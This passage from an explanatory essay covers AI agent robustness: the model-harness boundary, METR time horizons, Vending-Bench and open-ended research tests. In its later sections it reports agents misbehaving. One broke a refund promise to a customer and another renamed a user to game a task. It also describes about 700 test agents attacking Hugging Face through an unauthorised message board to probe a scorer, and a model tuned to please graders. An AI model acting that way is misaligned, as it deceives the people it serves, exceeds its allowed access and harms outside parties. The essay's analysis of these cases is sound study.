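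Astra cost much more than the human testers. Its 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the foundation paid testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The foundation estimates that the energy a tester's brain used on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity. A gap this large suggests that Astra used far more energy, although a company's prices are a poor measure of energy use. The results give no evidence that this difference is related to whether the parts have goals.

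ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model has general intelligence, and it said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove this. Astra can explore, work out rules and pursue a goal it has had to infer, which is what the games test. But the games are a closed world with fixed rules, much smaller than the large world in which Jaeger's organisms live. A player can rely on the same action having the same effect in the same situation, and on there being a way to win.

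## Language-model agents on long tasks

Companies now give language models tasks such as repairing a large program, running experiments or managing a business, which lack the fixed rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game. An agent on such a task has to keep track of its goal for a long time and notice its mistakes before they spoil later steps.

### What a language-model agent consists of

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its website rejects some customers' addresses. The agent has four main parts:

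- The **model** reads text and writes text.
- The **harness**, an ordinary program, decides what the model sees, carries out what it asks for and stops the work when a limit is reached.
- The **tools** are programs that the harness can run for the model, such as a search engine or a code interpreter.
- The **memory** is whatever text the harness keeps from earlier steps, such as notes, files and a record of past actions.

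The harness sends the model the company's request and a list of tools. The model outputs a command, in a format the harness can read, to open the code that checks addresses. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the text, and sends the full text back to the model, which chooses the next step.

None of these parts could find the fault alone. The harness cannot judge whether a step is sensible, and the model cannot open a file. The pair resembles Bagiński's scaffolded agent, because the harness can pursue the company's goal only by relying on the model's ability to plan. Engineers join the parts by hand, as they once joined modules for machine vision, although the most important part is now a trained network.

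### The text channel between model and harness

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) traces the brittleness of these agents to the boundary between a model that first learned to predict text and a harness that controls what happens. The paper calls this boundary a "cut" in allusion to René Descartes, who separated mind from body, but it makes no claim about minds. Whatever crosses the boundary has to take the form of text or a similar code.

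In animals, circuits in the spinal cord stabilise posture while other circuits select where to go, and each has its own internal state and way of learning. Dense connections keep hunger, alertness and the feeling of a slipping foot continuously available to the circuits that select the next movement. A language-model agent, unlike a brain, has a boundary between the model and the harness, so the model receives only the information about its situation that the harness writes down. If a tool takes ten times longer than usual and the harness doesn't record the delay, the model cannot treat it as a warning.

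The paper attributes several weaknesses to this arrangement. Superficial changes to a prompt, the format of a tool request or the way the harness stores notes can alter what the agent does, even though the task is the same. The model's written reasons look like a record of its thinking but may be rationalisations. A model that learned mostly from records of people's work may also misjudge what its own actions can achieve, and small errors can lead it into situations those records do not cover.

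Sensitivity to format is brittleness in the strict sense, but the paper reports no experiments on it and relies on older studies. One of these, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2024), reports that changing details such as the spacing and punctuation of prompts made the accuracy of one small model, Llama-2-13B, vary by up to 76 percentage points. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024) reports that models used information less reliably when it was in the middle of a long text than at either end. Both studies tested question answering rather than agents at work, and their models are several generations old. The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses are better evidence, since GPT-6 Astra played whole games in both and got very different scores.

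METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tries each new model on a small set of tasks before the full test. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff use this trial to choose a harness and remove spurious failures. The published results therefore describe how a model performs in a harness that suits it.

*The Cartesian Cut* discusses moving the boundary in either direction. With bounded services, the model only plans, forecasts or checks, and people decide what to do. Bad advice can still mislead them, especially once they stop checking it. Integrated agents instead learn to manage their memory, recover from errors and decide when to stop. MuZero, a program that learns its own model of a game and uses it to plan, is one example. Such agents should depend less on the wording of a prompt, but they need a lot of expensive experience, and developers lose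 convenient points for inspecting or blocking actions.

Ordinary agents are already becoming more integrated, because developers increasingly train models by trial and error on tasks that involve tools. The model learns when to retry or stop, though a harness still carries out its requests.

This diagnosis competes with the middle claim. An integrated agent would weaken the boundary without giving any of its weights a goal, and *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* states that it is not arguing that artificial agents must become more like brains. It also notes that a small fix to a harness can reveal abilities the model already had. A defender of the middle claim could reply that the spinal cord copes well because it solves problems of its own, as Levin's cells do. The comparison with brains cannot show whether the spinal cord copes well for that reason or because the connections are dense.

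### How METR measures long tasks

METR's time horizon expresses an agent's ability as the length of task it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and it records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

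chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model added to its chart in May 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 per cent success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 per cent. The technology writer Ramez Naam gives the 80 per cent horizon as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If METR's two figures were exact, the curve would predict failure on about 9 per cent of tasks that take a person one hour.

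The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 per cent threshold does not address reliability at all. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend, but they can still be much shorter than the 50 per cent horizon at any given time.

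METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was then using. An estimate needs some tasks that are too hard for the agent, and the best models had begun to solve the hardest ones. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 per cent.

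Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes of human time. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same account, the length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

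### Errors that accumulate and errors that agents repair

A simple model of long tasks treats every step as a new chance to fail, as with the long Blocksworld plans. If an agent makes an error at each step with probability *e*, and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is:

(1 − e)^n

Now suppose that the agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do any harm. The chance becomes:

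(1 − e(1 − r))^n

| Agent | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of error per step, no repairs | 82% | 13% |
| 2% chance of error per step, nine in ten errors repaired | 98% | 82% |

The two agents make mistakes equally often, but the one that repairs most of its errors does as well over 100 steps as the other does over 10. This fits METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

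Accumulated slips cannot be the full explanation, however. If the risk of a fatal error were the same in every minute of work, an agent's 80 per cent horizon would be about 32 per cent of its 50 per cent horizon. A 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would then imply an 80 per cent horizon of 5 hours 9 minutes, well above METR's figure for Mythos Preview.

The results for single tasks differ even more from the simple model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded on every attempt for about a third, failed on every attempt for another third, and had mixed results for the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts would all have the same result for only about 3 per cent of tasks.

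The agent's success therefore depends heavily on which task it receives. If it fails a task every time, the cause may be a missing skill rather than brittleness. METR's tests rarely distinguish between the two, because they vary the task but not the circumstances in which the agent attempts it.

METR's tasks may also make recovering from mistakes look easier than it is. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real work. In the tasks, a program scores every result, no other agents get in the way, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks punish a single mistake. Some mistakes in real work can't be undone, because a programmer can't take back an email that has reached a customer the way they can rerun a failed test.

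### A vending machine that a model ran

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents could run a simple business over a long period. The agent starts with $500 and has to order stock, fill a simulated vending machine, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried.

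In one run, though, it treated an order as delivered when it had not arrived, and its attempts to restock the machine failed. It decided to close the business, which the simulation did not allow. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report a financial crime to the FBI.

Each step of running this business is easy, and the same model handled deliveries well in other runs. One false belief was enough to make a run fail, because each later decision relied on it. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the model's context window filled up, so running out of memory is an unlikely cause.

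Later models became much steadier. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in a revised test that simulates a year, according to Andon Labs, the company behind the test. The rules differ between the two versions, so the balances are not directly comparable. Andon Labs had told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and the model pursued that goal at one customer's expense by promising a refund that it then chose not to send.

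### Research without an answer key

Research often lacks a measure of success as clear as a bank balance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, but the agents evidently kept working to the end, so they did not fail for lack of stamina.

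METR's new tasks gave a similar result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The article's explanation is that training by trial and error works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is much harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. This explanation does not involve the goals of a system's parts.

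METR has also compared what agents and people achieve for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Six AI models each started from a highly optimised record entry and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster, respectively, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Agents were better value than people only on small budgets, up to $3,300 for the best agent.

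The weak claim would predict that pattern, if one accepts money as a proxy for data and energy. But prices also depend on many other things, and the cost didn't include the ideas and experience of the people in the contest.

Naam argues that agents' performance in everyday work falls further short of their benchmark results than most readers realise. Using data published by Google and OpenAI, he calculates that models reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his allowance for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's trend were 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI.

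Some of that difference comes from how METR measures task length. It times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert may need as little as a tenth of the time. A task that takes an expert 16 minutes could then take a newcomer 2 hours 40 minutes, which would reduce the gap at OpenAI to about a factor of three. Brittleness may explain some of the rest. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is checked automatically.

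### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of agents kept pursuing an aim that nobody had meant them to have. During an OpenAI test of their computer security skills, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

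OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but they shared their findings on an unauthorised message board, so one agent's discovery could help the others. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. According to METR, the agents seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

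Whether this was robust agency depends on the goal it is measured against, which need not be a good one. The agents failed to give OpenAI what it wanted, a test of their skills within set limits. Their behaviour looks much more robust as an effort to understand the scorer, since they pooled their work and kept going for days in a setting that the test's designers had not planned.

But this was one incident, and a fair measure of robustness has to count failures as well as successes. About 500 of the agents on the board did not join in. Nobody deliberately changed the conditions to see whether the agents that did join in would find a new approach.

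Chasing a score is also a familiar weakness in AI systems. Miehling and colleagues cite an agent in a simulated workplace that could not find the person it needed to contact, so it renamed another user to match. METR checks its test runs for similar tricks before it publishes a time horizon. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. He added that it is very good at producing what an automatic grader will rate highly.

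One possible explanation is that a high score and useful work usually go together in training, so an agent can learn to pursue the score without the difference showing until a new situation separates the two. Such an agent would be robust in pursuing its own goal but brittle in pursuing its developers' goal. This is more dangerous than ordinary brittleness because the agent keeps pursuing the wrong goal instead of stopping.

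The number of agents may account for much of their persistence. Suppose that each of 700 agents has an independent 1 per cent chance of finding a useful next step, and that all of them can see what any one finds. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^700 ≈ 99.9 per cent

A group of unreliable searchers becomes reliable when its members share what they find. The group's real chance of success would be lower if the agents ran on the same model, because copies share blind spots, just as every copy of a given version of KataGo misjudges the same rings of stones.

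The 1,200 agents are hard to describe individually as parts that are not agents. Each had a task, chose its own actions and could join the attack or stay out of it, so each pursued a goal at its own scale. Only a stricter definition, such as Gardner and Baulin's, would exclude them. Miehling and colleagues call any language model with tools an "agent", and argue that a group of them can reason about cause and effect in ways that its members cannot.

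A defender of the middle claim could therefore accept the incident as a case of a persistent whole with agents inside it. But each of those agents was a model with a harness, tools and stored text, and none had parts that were obviously agents. The defender would then have to claim that a single agent of this kind is brittle and that combining many of them makes up for it.

A harmless task could test this. Researchers could give one agent a large budget, divide an equal budget among many agents that share a message board, and change the conditions halfway through. If the group lost less performance than the single agent, researchers would need to compare it with a third system that made the same number of attempts, all assigned by a central program. The results would suggest that the members' own goals had helped only if the group also had an advantage over this third system.
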